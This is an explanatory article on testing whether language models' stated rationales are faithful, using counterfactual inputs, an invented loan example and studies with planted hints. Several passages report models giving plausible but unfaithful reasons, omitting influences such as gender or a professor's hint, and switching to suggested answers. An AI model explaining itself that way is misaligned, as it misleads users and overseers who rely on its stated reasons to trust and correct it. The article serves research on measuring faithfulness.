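# Turning vague natural-language rationales into testable predictions

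## Why a stated reason cannot be tested as it stands

Language models can give a reason for nearly any answer they produce. A model that rejects a loan application will, if asked, give the reason that the applicant earns too little. People tend to treat such a reason as information about how the model decided, and they act on it. The applicant looks for better-paid work, and the bank tells its regulator that income drives its refusals. Whether the reason is true of the model is an empirical question, but because it is stated in ordinary prose, someone has to settle exactly what it means before anyone can test it. Formalization means rewriting a reason as a claim precise enough that some observable result would contradict it.

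The target model is the model whose reasons are being tested, and a rationale is the reason it gives in words for an answer. A chain of thought is a rationale in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. A post-hoc explanation is a rationale that the model writes after it has answered.

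Contrary to their expectations, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that chains of thought, which come before the answer, did not substantially outperform post-hoc explanations in helping people anticipate other answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model can also settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict five small models' final yes-or-no answers from their internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored above 0.98 for every model on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable social behavior. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most, the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. These models have between 1.5 and 9 billion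 parameters, so the figures may not carry over to large current systems, but they show that reasoning written before an answer was not necessarily used to reach it.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale matches what drives the target model's answers. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale sounds to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and they invented a system to show the harm. The system highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, but it chooses them at random, from the content words when the answer is right and from the punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with this system do better at their task because the highlighted punctuation helps them recognize wrong answers, even though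 the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people should have no part in rating an explanation's faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only report whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg also asked researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation is an approximation and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

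A model's stated reason can leave out part of the computation that produced its answer. Barez and colleagues recount how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of that computation used something like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That is a correct way to add the numbers, but it omits the lookup table.

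Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, suspect that people go on reading chains of thought for insight, despite their known faults, because they are so accessible and so plausible. The habit extends to researchers. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rest a central claim on its being a true account of the model's computation. (GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, so the estimate is itself one model's reading of other people's prose.)

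### Why testers look at behavior

Lindsey and colleagues traced a computation from the inside, but this is rare. For most models and most answers, nobody knows the true causes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the usual workaround, which is to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

A reason for one answer has implications for other answers, and these can be tested. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model says that eagles can fly and gives as its reason that all birds can fly. Anyone who believes the reason will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. The penguin question is a counterfactual input, meaning an altered or related version of the original. If the model answers that penguins cannot fly, the reason has led people to predict the wrong answer, and the tester has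 learned this without examining the model's internals. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) state the general principle in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. An explanation's simulatability is how well it does this.

One case from Mayne and colleagues shows how clear-cut such a test can be. They gave GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which driving straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". A model that followed this principle would still drive on if the sexes were swapped, but when they were, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Mayne and colleagues took only one answer per input, so chance may have affected the result, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on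 the same question.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that all tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine its inner workings. In their view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since the process that writes the explanation could be separate from the one that picks the answer and their outputs could still be consistent. They are right about what the tests measure, but how much it matters depends on what the rationale is for. A declined applicant who asks for the reason mostly wants to know what to change, which depends on how the model would answer other applications.

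A behavioral test must be one the rationale could fail, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires of any check on an explanation. The principle about active measures could fail because it was blunt, but most rationales are vaguer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that accuracy requires a definite claim. The explanations they study, which pick out or score the input features that mattered, do not by themselves specify one. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send after refusing credit. It has to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, but the official guidance does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Rationales written in free prose also add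 hedges and qualifications.

### A loan application

The following example is invented, figures included. An applicant with an income of 32,000 and contract work asks for a loan of 20,000. A language model that can only approve or decline turns her down and explains:

"I declined mainly because her income is rather low for the amount; with a higher income she would probably be approved."

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. The tester therefore submits it 30 times, and the model declines 27 times. The tester then writes new versions, each differing from the original in one detail, and submits each version 30 times. The effect of an edit is the change in how often the model declines, in percentage points.

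| Application (invented data) | Declined | Share declined | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: income 32,000, loan 20,000, contract work | 27 of 30 | 90% | – |
| Income 38,000 | 24 of 30 | 80% | −10 points |
| Income 48,000 | 18 of 30 | 60% | −30 points |
| Income 64,000 | 6 of 30 | 20% | −70 points |
| Loan 10,000 | 21 of 30 | 70% | −20 points |
| Permanent job | 12 of 30 | 40% | −50 points |

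Tests of real models rarely give results this clean. Even with these results, it is hard to tell whether the numbers are consistent with the model's sentence.

### Four kinds of vagueness

The first difficulty is the hedge in the model's explanation, which was that she would "probably" be approved with a higher income. In the table, she is approved in 20% of runs at 38,000, 40% at 48,000 and 80% at 64,000. One refusal at a higher income does not contradict "probably", but some number of refusals must, or the explanation makes no testable claim. The word is also ambiguous. It could mean that most runs at a given higher income end in approval, or that most of the higher incomes one might try would be enough. It could also be a polite habit that expresses no probability.

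"Mainly" and "rather" raise a different problem, since each implies a comparison without giving the scale. Income is the main reason only if it matters more than the other reasons. A permanent job lowers the share of refusals by 50 points, while doubling the income lowers it by 70 and raising the income by half lowers it by 30. Which factor matters more therefore depends on how large a raise the tester considers a fair match for a change of contract. "Rather low for the amount" also leaves its standard unstated. Read literally, it is about income in proportion to the loan. Doubling the income and halving the loan both bring her income to 3.2 times the loan, yet the model declines 6 times in one case and 21 times in the other. That difference is odd on the literal reading, but not if the phrase is a loose way of saying "low".

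The scope of the reason is also unclear. The sentence mentions a higher income but not how much higher, and 38,000 is higher than 32,000. A reason is normally supposed to hold for more than one case, but this one is about one woman. It does not specify whether the same would be true of a man with her figures, or of someone with her income and a permanent job. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem with human annotators. A model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. The annotators disagreed about whether this implied anything about whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some thought it did, because it showed that the model answered such questions by comparing lifespans. Others thought it did not, because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Both readings are sensible, but the turtle question tests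 the explanation only under the first.

The last kind of vagueness lies in what the rationale leaves out. The model never mentioned the applicant's job, yet giving her a permanent job cuts the refusals from 27 to 12. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) take an explanation that cites some parts of the input to imply that the other parts had no influence. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a man of 54 or a woman of 26. Over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited traits, skills and age but never gender. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

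That example is persuasive because the model should have mentioned gender if it mattered. But it is generally harsh to treat every unmentioned factor as denied, since no short rationale can list everything. Barez and colleagues require a faithful rationale to disclose all the critical causes, but not to put every internal computation into words. In the loan case, "mainly" implies that income was not the only reason. The tester has to decide whether the other reasons could include something as large as 50 points, because the rationale doesn't specify this.

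### From the sentence to a verdict

Judging whether a rationale is faithful takes six steps. A person can do any of them, but a second language model often does several.

1. Read the claim. A reader, who may be a person, a program or a model, decides what the rationale asserts. For the loan, one possible reading is that a higher income, with nothing else changed, brings the share of refusals below half.
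2. Fix the input class, which is the set of inputs on which the rationale is supposed to make a prediction. That might be this applicant at any income between 40,000 and 70,000, or all contract workers who ask for more than half their income.
3. Make the inputs. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions, ten for each explanation in their set of yes-or-no questions. Matton and colleagues had a model edit one concept at a time, such as the candidates' ages. Mayne and colleagues avoided invented edits and took existing records from public datasets, in most cases ones that differed from the original in at most two features.
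4. Predict. A simulator, again a person or a model, works out from the rationale what the target model should answer to each new input, without seeing what it did answer.
5. Sample. The tester puts the inputs to the target model, preferably many times each. One run at an income of 48,000 would have come out as an approval or a refusal, and either would have hidden the fact that the model is split 40 to 60.
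6. Compare the predictions with the answers, and decide how much disagreement counts against the rationale.

The loan table contains the results of making the inputs and sampling the answers, and these results are the same for every tester. Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements between published faithfulness measures to different choices about what the explanation claims, which alternatives the claim is about and how strictly it has to hold. In their view, the idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so better measurement alone will not settle them, and testers should justify each choice by what the explanation will be used for. For the loan sentence, two careful testers could make different choices and reach opposite verdicts from the same counts.

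## The different claims one rationale can make

A tester can turn the loan model's sentence into at least five different claims, and the same counts refute only some of them. Let $d(x)$ be the share of runs in which the model declines application $x$. For the original application, this share is 0.9. Let $x_f$ be the same application with one factor $f$ changed, such as the income.

| Form of claim | The loan sentence in that form | Formula | Result that refutes it |
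|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | The model declines anyone whose income is less than twice the loan | $d(x) > 0.5$ for every $x$ with property $P$ | One such applicant whom the model usually approves |
| Contribution | Her income made a refusal more likely | $d(x) > d(x_f)$ | Raising her income does not lower the share of refusals |
| Decisive factor | With a higher income she would have got the loan | $d(x) > 0.5 > d(x_f)$ | Most runs still decline her |
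| Comparison | Income mattered more than anything else | $d(x) - d(x_f) > d(x) - d(x_g)$ for every other factor $g$ | Another factor has a larger effect |
| Relation | Only the ratio of loan to income mattered | $d(x) = d(y)$ whenever $x$ and $y$ have the same ratio and are otherwise alike | Same ratio, different shares of refusals |

The general rule fails, because the model declines the applicant in only 40% of runs when she has a permanent job but the same income and loan request. The contribution claim holds, because every raise in income lowers the share of refusals. Whether income was decisive depends on the size of the raise, since most runs approve her at 64,000 but most still decline her at 48,000. The comparison depends on the size of the raise in the same way.

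These claims also need different amounts of evidence. One applicant who is an exception can disprove a general rule, but no number of applicants who fit the rule will prove it. One edit with a clear effect is enough to show that a factor contributed to a decision, but an edit with no effect doesn't rule this out, because the edit may have been too small.

### Necessary or sufficient

A "decisive" factor can be necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer, or sufficient, meaning that keeping it would preserve the answer even if other things changed. The applicant's income looks necessary, since doubling it turns most refusals into approvals. But it isn't sufficient, because if she has a permanent job, most runs end in approval on the same income. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a necessary reason, under which the answer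 must change whatever value replaces the old one. Some decisions have no necessary reason under this definition. A low income would hardly ever qualify, because lowering it further would not get her the loan.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rationales for both necessity and sufficiency. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families matched 100 invented clients with financial advisors and rated 100 invented prompts for risk, each time naming the three factors that had influenced them most. To measure necessity, the researchers changed one factor and recorded how often the answer changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept that factor, removed the other changeable information and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

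The measurements for the two meanings of "most influenced" did not always put the cited factors in the same order. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, their average agreement for each model was between 0.18 and 0.35 on the advisor task and between 0.38 and 0.87 on the risk task. A tester who doesn't decide which meaning to use could therefore mark a correct ranking as wrong.

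### Low for the amount

Taken literally, "rather low for the amount" is the relation claim in the table. Doubling the income and halving the loan both cut the ratio of loan to income from 0.625 to 0.3125, but the refusal rate was 20% with the doubled income and 70% with the halved loan. With 30 runs each, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. The results contradict the ratio reading but not the claim that "income contributed".

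The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the ratio mattered along with other things, because both edits lower the ratio and reduce refusals. But the edits would also reduce refusals if the model used income and loan size separately and never compared them. A more direct test would be to double both figures, to an income of 64,000 and a loan of 40,000. The ratio would stay at 0.625, so a model that used only the ratio would still decline about 90% of the time.

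The phrase may also be stock wording. A sample refusal form that American lenders can use, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, includes the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A model that has read many such letters could use their wording without having compared the applicant's income with the amount requested.

### Partial and joint reasons

A stated reason can be true without being the whole reason, which matters when a tester derives predictions from it by logic. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it or does neither. They treated each explanation as a logical relation between something in the sentence and something in the picture, then used that relation to rewrite the sentence and derive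 the answer the model should give for the new version.

Suppose the picture shows a man asleep on a sofa and the sentence is "a man is running". The model labels the pair a contradiction, with the explanation that sleeping is not running. The method replaces "running" with "sleeping" and predicts that the model will now accept the sentence. If the model still labels the pair a contradiction, the explanation is unfaithful.

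Sia and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation assumes the stated reason is sufficient. If the sentence had been "a man is running in a park", the same explanation would be true but partial. The rewritten sentence, "a man is sleeping in a park", would still contradict the picture, so the model would be right to reject it, but the test would count that rejection against the explanation.

Rewriting can also go wrong. Simple substitution turns the sentence "the boy is outside" and the explanation that a tire swing is usually outside into "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues therefore had a small language model do the rewriting from handwritten examples. They then tested whether the resulting scores could separate cases where the model and human annotators agreed about a new sentence from cases where they disagreed. The separation measured between 0.58 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5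 is chance and 1 is perfect. This modest result depended on leaving out cases in which most annotators did not give the answer that the logic required. When those cases were included, the results were negative.

Factors that act together cause another problem. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a lender whose risk score rises by 4 when an applicant has both a short credit history and high use of existing credit, but not when she has only one of them. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common way of dividing the score gives each joint factor half of their shared effect, or 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors.

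The opposite can happen when either of two factors is enough for a penalty. Changing only one of them does nothing, so a tester who edits one factor at a time will conclude that neither mattered. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an autonomous system fails in a scene full of obstacles. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent the failure, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough to cause it. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent it. So when a single edit has no effect, the result refutes the claim that the edit would have helped, but not the claim that the factor played a part.

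### What silence means

The loan model's rationale left out contract work, although a permanent job cuts refusals by 50 points. One view is that this omission amounts to denying that contract work mattered, because people expect an explanation to include the important reasons. An applicant who hears only about her income will assume that her contract mattered little, and she will look for a raise when a permanent job might have been easier to get.

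American lending rules protect this expectation. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal. The sample form has a separate entry for "Temporary or irregular employment". Barez and colleagues require a similar completeness, and in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) annotators count a chain of thought's dwelling on support for the chosen answer while neglecting the alternatives as a sign of unfaithfulness.

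The other view is that every explanation leaves something out. The CFPB comment itself says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought has to compress a computation spread across a whole network into a few lines of prose, so an omission may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful.

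Zaman and Srivastava tested this with cues, hints planted in the prompt. One cue stated that a Stanford professor favored a particular option, always one that the model had not chosen on its own. When three small models switched to the suggested option, at least 80% of their rationales failed to mention the cue. They then generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several rationales would mention it. With the professor cue, sixteen rationales raised this chance to nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra rationales made little difference when the cue was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option.

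The figure of 0.9 offers little reassurance to someone who reads only one rationale. If every rationale were equally likely to mention the cue, a 13% chance each time would be enough to reach 0.9 in sixteen tries, and that reader would usually learn nothing about the professor. But the experiment does show that one rationale that omits a factor is weak evidence that the model never discloses it. Omission across many samples is much stronger evidence.

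Zaman and Srivastava also found that many of the silent rationales passed other tests. In one setting, replacing the rationale with an ellipsis changed the answer about 60% of the time. This suggests that the model was using the rationale, which could still have left out some of what affected the answer.

The right test depends on whether a rationale implies that the factors it omits had no influence. If it does, the tester must edit the omitted factors as well as the stated ones, and must decide how large an effect an omitted factor may have. Without such a limit, every rationale would fail, because some unmentioned detail will always have a slight influence. If the rationale implies nothing about omitted factors, the tester can check only the stated ones, and a model could pass every time by citing a factor with a real but minor influence.

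A compromise is to read a rationale as implying only that no omitted factor mattered more than a cited one. Pawar and colleagues applied this standard to the advisor task and found that at least one omitted factor outscored the weakest of the three cited factors in 57.6% of responses when they measured necessity and 58.1% when they measured sufficiency. On the risk task the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%, so measuring necessity instead of sufficiency nearly tripled the rate of apparent omissions. The advisor figures may be too high. Each client had 18 features, and Pawar and colleagues compared the best of the 15 uncited ones with the worst of the three cited ones using three trials per feature, so an uncited feature could come out ahead by luck.

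### Missing premises

A rationale rarely contains every step that a prediction needs, so the reader has to supply the rest. Chen and colleagues asked annotators whether the rationale logically implied an answer to the new question, and let them use common sense to decide. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so an annotator should set the question aside. Even with these instructions, annotators agreed only moderately.

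The model might not have learned that pigs are omnivores, in which case it could answer that pigs can't use chopsticks and still be consistent with its rationale. Chen and colleagues decided that annotators should rely on human knowledge anyway, because checking the model's background knowledge for every new question would be slow and difficult. That makes sense if the aim is to learn whether rationales help people, since people will fill the gaps from their own knowledge. But a wrong prediction could then mean either that the model doesn't follow its stated rule or that it lacks a fact. A tester who needs to know which can ask the model about the fact directly, and only has to do so for the predictions that failed.

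The missing premise in the loan rationale is how much income would be enough for a loan of 20,000. A banker would supply it from lending practice and the applicant would guess, so they might well expect different answers at an income of 48,000.

### Strict and charitable readings

"With a higher income she would probably be approved" could mean that any higher income would get her approved in most runs. The table refutes this, since the model still declines her 80% of the time at 38,000. But few people who say this mean that any raise, however small, would be enough, so the result probably doesn't refute what the model actually claimed.

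A charitable reader might take the sentence to mean that she would be approved at some income. The table supports this, since the model approved her at 64,000. But if it had declined her at 64,000, a defender of the rationale could have proposed 100,000, and then 200,000, so no result would count against the rationale. The tester can avoid this by naming the incomes before seeing the answers.

When the strict reading of a rationale implies the charitable one, the choice between them affects the verdict only if the rationale fails the strict test but passes the charitable one. "Low for the amount" is one of these difficult cases. It fails on the strict reading, that only the ratio mattered. It passes on the charitable reading, that a low income contributed, but this reading ignores the words "for the amount".

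An applicant who takes those words literally may ask for half as much money, which is easier than doubling her income and has the same effect on the ratio. The model would still decline her 70% of the time. Because she would rely on the phrase to decide what to do next, it is reasonable to test the model against the literal reading. A bank that only wanted to confirm that income plays some part in its refusals could accept the looser reading.

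### When the output is free text

The claims so far concern answers from a short list, such as approve or decline. Sia and colleagues note that their logical method is hard to extend to open-ended text. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model's rationale is that a summary should include the key event, and the next article is about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, a reader can expect the summary to mention the ceremony. But the rationale doesn't determine the wording, so many different summaries would be consistent with it.

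Limpijankit and colleagues therefore treat the rationale as a claim about what the output will contain. GPT-4 Turbo summarized news articles and answered medical questions, giving a rationale each time. It also split each rationale into small units, such as "the key event" or "persistent nasal discharge", and wrote three new inputs per rationale. Student annotators first checked whether a new input contained all the relevant units, since otherwise no prediction about it follows from the rationale. They then measured the rationale's precision, which is the share of predicted units that appeared in the model's new output. For medical questions, they looked for the patient's details in the input and the recommendations in the output.

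| Result from the human evaluation | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales split into units correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs containing all the relevant units | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post-hoc explanation | 0.89 | 0.59 |

A larger evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 used GPT-4 Turbo in place of the annotators. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions.

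Limpijankit and colleagues also gave the model its original rationale when it wrote new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores are low because models don't follow their rationales, not because of the test. This doesn't quite follow, because the check shows only that a model can score perfectly when it can copy from the rationale. It doesn't show that the model's advice to one patient was a claim about what it would tell the next.

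In the paper's example, a model might advise someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise to exercise less intensely. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might sensibly advise them to stop taking it. But because the new question still contains the original symptom, the test treats the original advice as correct, and a model that responds to the new information scores lower.

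The summarization scores may be too high for a different reason. The model was instructed to keep its rationales for summaries abstract and warned of a heavy penalty for being too specific. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted much of the content without seeing the rationale.

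## Language models as readers: deciding what a rationale says

A person can choose between readings for a few dozen rationales, but tests of faithfulness often involve thousands, so testers usually give the job to a program or a second language model. The model gets the rationale and a prompt such as "Does this text give the hint as a reason for the answer?" It returns a label, a list of factors or an executable predicate, which is a rule that a computer can apply to a new input to get a prediction.

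Each of these outputs changes the loan model's sentence. In the original, the model declined "mainly because her income is rather low for the amount", and she would "probably" be approved with a higher income.

| Output | What a reader might return | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Label: is income a stated reason? | Yes | "Mainly" and "probably" are gone |
| List of factors | Income, loan amount | A comparison has become two separate factors |
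| Executable predicate | Predict approval if her income is at least 48,000 and nothing else changes | The reader made up the 48,000 |

The verdict depends on the made-up number. The loan model still declined 60% of the time at 48,000, so the predicate fails. It would have passed with 64,000 instead, and the rationale contains neither figure.

### When a program does the reading

A program takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same text, but it checks only what its author thought to look for. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of small models with what their internal activations suggested they had done. In one task, the models had to write out a long multiplication, with two partial products and their sum. A program classified the rationale as describing step-by-step calculation if the two products added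 up to the final answer.

One model working out 62 × 79 wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. The program recorded that this rationale did not describe step-by-step calculation, though a person would say that it did, with an addition error. The program's reading conflicted with internal evidence suggesting that the model had used the products, so Hong and colleagues classed the rationale as unfaithful. Such cases made up 26.2% of the multiplication results for Llama 3.1 8B. The check was precise, but it measured whether the sum was right rather than what the rationale claimed.

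### Three readers and 10,276 traces

The largest comparison of readers used planted hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. The readers judged whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its trace, the reasoning it wrote before its answer. If it had, the trace counted as faithful.

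A companion study by the same author compared three readers on these traces. A pattern matcher that searched for phrases such as "stanford professor" and "previous conversation" rated 74.4% of them faithful. When a panel of three models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash) then voted on the traces without a match, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 read all the traces and rated 69.7% faithful. Because the traces were the same each time, the 13-point spread comes entirely from differences between the readers.

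| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Traces | Faithful, matcher plus panel | Faithful, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list B as the answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects B | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
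| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed B | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap was widest for the professor hint. The companion study counted 883 traces in which the matcher and panel found an acknowledgment but Sonnet did not, and two in which only Sonnet found one.

Researchers often summarize agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

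$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random but kept its own overall rate of "yes". A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the professor hint, the readers agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 traces, or 56.5%. Their "yes" rates were 97.3% and 53.9%, so they would agree by chance on 53.7%. Kappa is therefore 0.028 divided by 0.463, or 0.06. The highest kappa the companion study found for any hint was 0.42, for the grader hint.

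The two readers had a kappa of only 0.06 because they applied different standards, not because they answered at random. Nearly every trace that met the stricter standard also met the looser one. Of the roughly 1,100 professor traces that Sonnet accepted, the matcher and panel accepted all but two. The readers' overall acceptance rates were so far apart that kappa could hardly have been higher, whichever traces each reader accepted.

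### Mention and dependence

The looser standard, mention, requires only that the trace refer to the hint, while the stricter one, dependence, requires the trace to present the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The pattern matcher detects the reference to the professor and rates the trace faithful. Sonnet was instructed to answer "no" if the model mentioned the hint but then reasoned independently, so it rates the same trace unfaithful.

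The two standards suit different purposes. Mention may be enough for someone who monitors a model for outside influence and only needs to know that the prompt included the professor's hint. Dependence is the better standard for testing a rationale against behavior, because it yields the prediction that the answer would have been different without the hint. Mention yields no prediction, and using it as the standard can even give credit for a false statement that B was reached independently. Such a statement is probably false here, since every one of these models changed its answer when the hint appeared.

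A trace that claims independence is probably wrong, but not certainly, because answers also change for other reasons. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that randomness and small differences in the prompt made models switch answers around 1% to 5% of the time, so a few of these traces may be accurate.

The 82.6% from the matcher and panel together mixes two standards, so it doesn't measure either one. A trace that matched a pattern only had to mention the hint, while the rest went to the panel, which was instructed to require dependence on the hint.

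The same problem would arise with loans. A model might explain a refusal by writing, "I noted her income, but the contract work settled it." A program that searches for "income" would list income as a reason for the refusal, although the sentence gives it less weight than the contract work.

### Findings that change with the reader

The more lenient reader raised some models' scores more than others, which changed their ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to the matcher and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh according to Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved the other way, from ninth to third. The companion study found a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two orderings, where 1 means identical, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.90. In *Lie to Me*, Young nevertheless writes that relative rankings "remain stable across both classifiers",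 although the two orderings agree on which model came last and disagree on which came first.

Young's conclusion that models are least open about social pressure (the professor and the reminder of an earlier answer) also depends on Sonnet. By the matcher and panel's count, models acknowledged the professor hint most often.

The OLMo result may be due to truncation. The panel received only 4,000 characters of each trace, while Sonnet received 8,000, and OLMo's traces were among the longest. Some acknowledgments may have been in the part that the panel didn't receive. Young suggests instead that Sonnet detected dependence on the hint in traces where the patterns missed it, but the panel had the same instructions as Sonnet and would have received those traces too.

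The result also depends on which text the reader is given. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it found the hint in 93% of the traces and in none of the final answers. The system prompt told the models to give the final answer as a single letter, so a model that followed this instruction could not mention the hint there. This may explain the gap, which Young interprets as models suppressing what they had recognized.

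All of this comes from two preprints by one author, both using the same planted hints in multiple-choice questions. Nobody labeled the traces by hand, so the comparison can show that the readers disagree but not which is right.

Young's figures also can't be compared directly with earlier ones. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. In Young's study, the rate for the same model was 74.8% with Sonnet as the reader and 94.8% with the matcher and panel. Young used more explicit hints, possibly a later version of the model, and a different criterion for acknowledgment. Results can be closer when both the cue and the question to the reader are similar. Chua and Evans asked their reader whether the trace suggested that the model would have chosen differently without the professor, and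 got 59% for DeepSeek-R1. Sonnet's figure for the professor hint was 62.1%.

### Content that the reader adds or drops

A reader can find things in a rationale that aren't there. *C2-Faith (2026)* tested this by deleting known steps from chains of thought and asking language models how complete the reasoning was. The models systematically overestimated its completeness. One plausible explanation is that they fill gaps from their own knowledge, as people do. This is a serious fault for formalization, because a model can credit a rationale with stating a factor it omits.

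Sonnet may have done something similar with the metadata hint, the only hint on which it was more generous than the matcher and panel. Some models wrote that an answer fit "the expected format", and Sonnet took this as an indirect reference to the tags in the prompt. That reading may be right, but Sonnet's prompt had described the hint and stated that the model changed its answer to match it, so Sonnet was looking for a connection that someone reading only the trace might not have made.

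Dropping hedges biases the verdict in the other direction, against the model. If a reader turns "she would probably be approved" into "she would be approved", one refusal at 64,000 refutes the claim, and the loan model refused 6 times in 30 at that income. The model would fail because of a certainty that was not in its rationale. A yes-or-no label can't record "probably", so even a careful reader loses the word unless the output format includes a field for it.

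### Checking the reader against people

The obvious safeguard is to have people label a sample and compare. The comparison can mislead if it reports only the share of matching labels. Zaman and Srivastava hand-labeled 100 rationales from models that had switched to a hinted answer, and the labels from their reader, gpt-oss-20b, matched 80 of them. The percentages they report imply these counts:

| | Reader found an acknowledgment | Reader found none |
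|---|---|---|
| People found an acknowledgment | 5 | 11 |
| People found none | 9 | 75 |

A reader that always answered "no" would have matched 84. Kappa comes to about 0.22. The reader reported 14 acknowledgments, 9 of them false, and missed 11 of the 16 real ones. GPT-4o did better on the same rationales, with 87 matches and one false acknowledgment, but it missed 12 of the 16 real ones.

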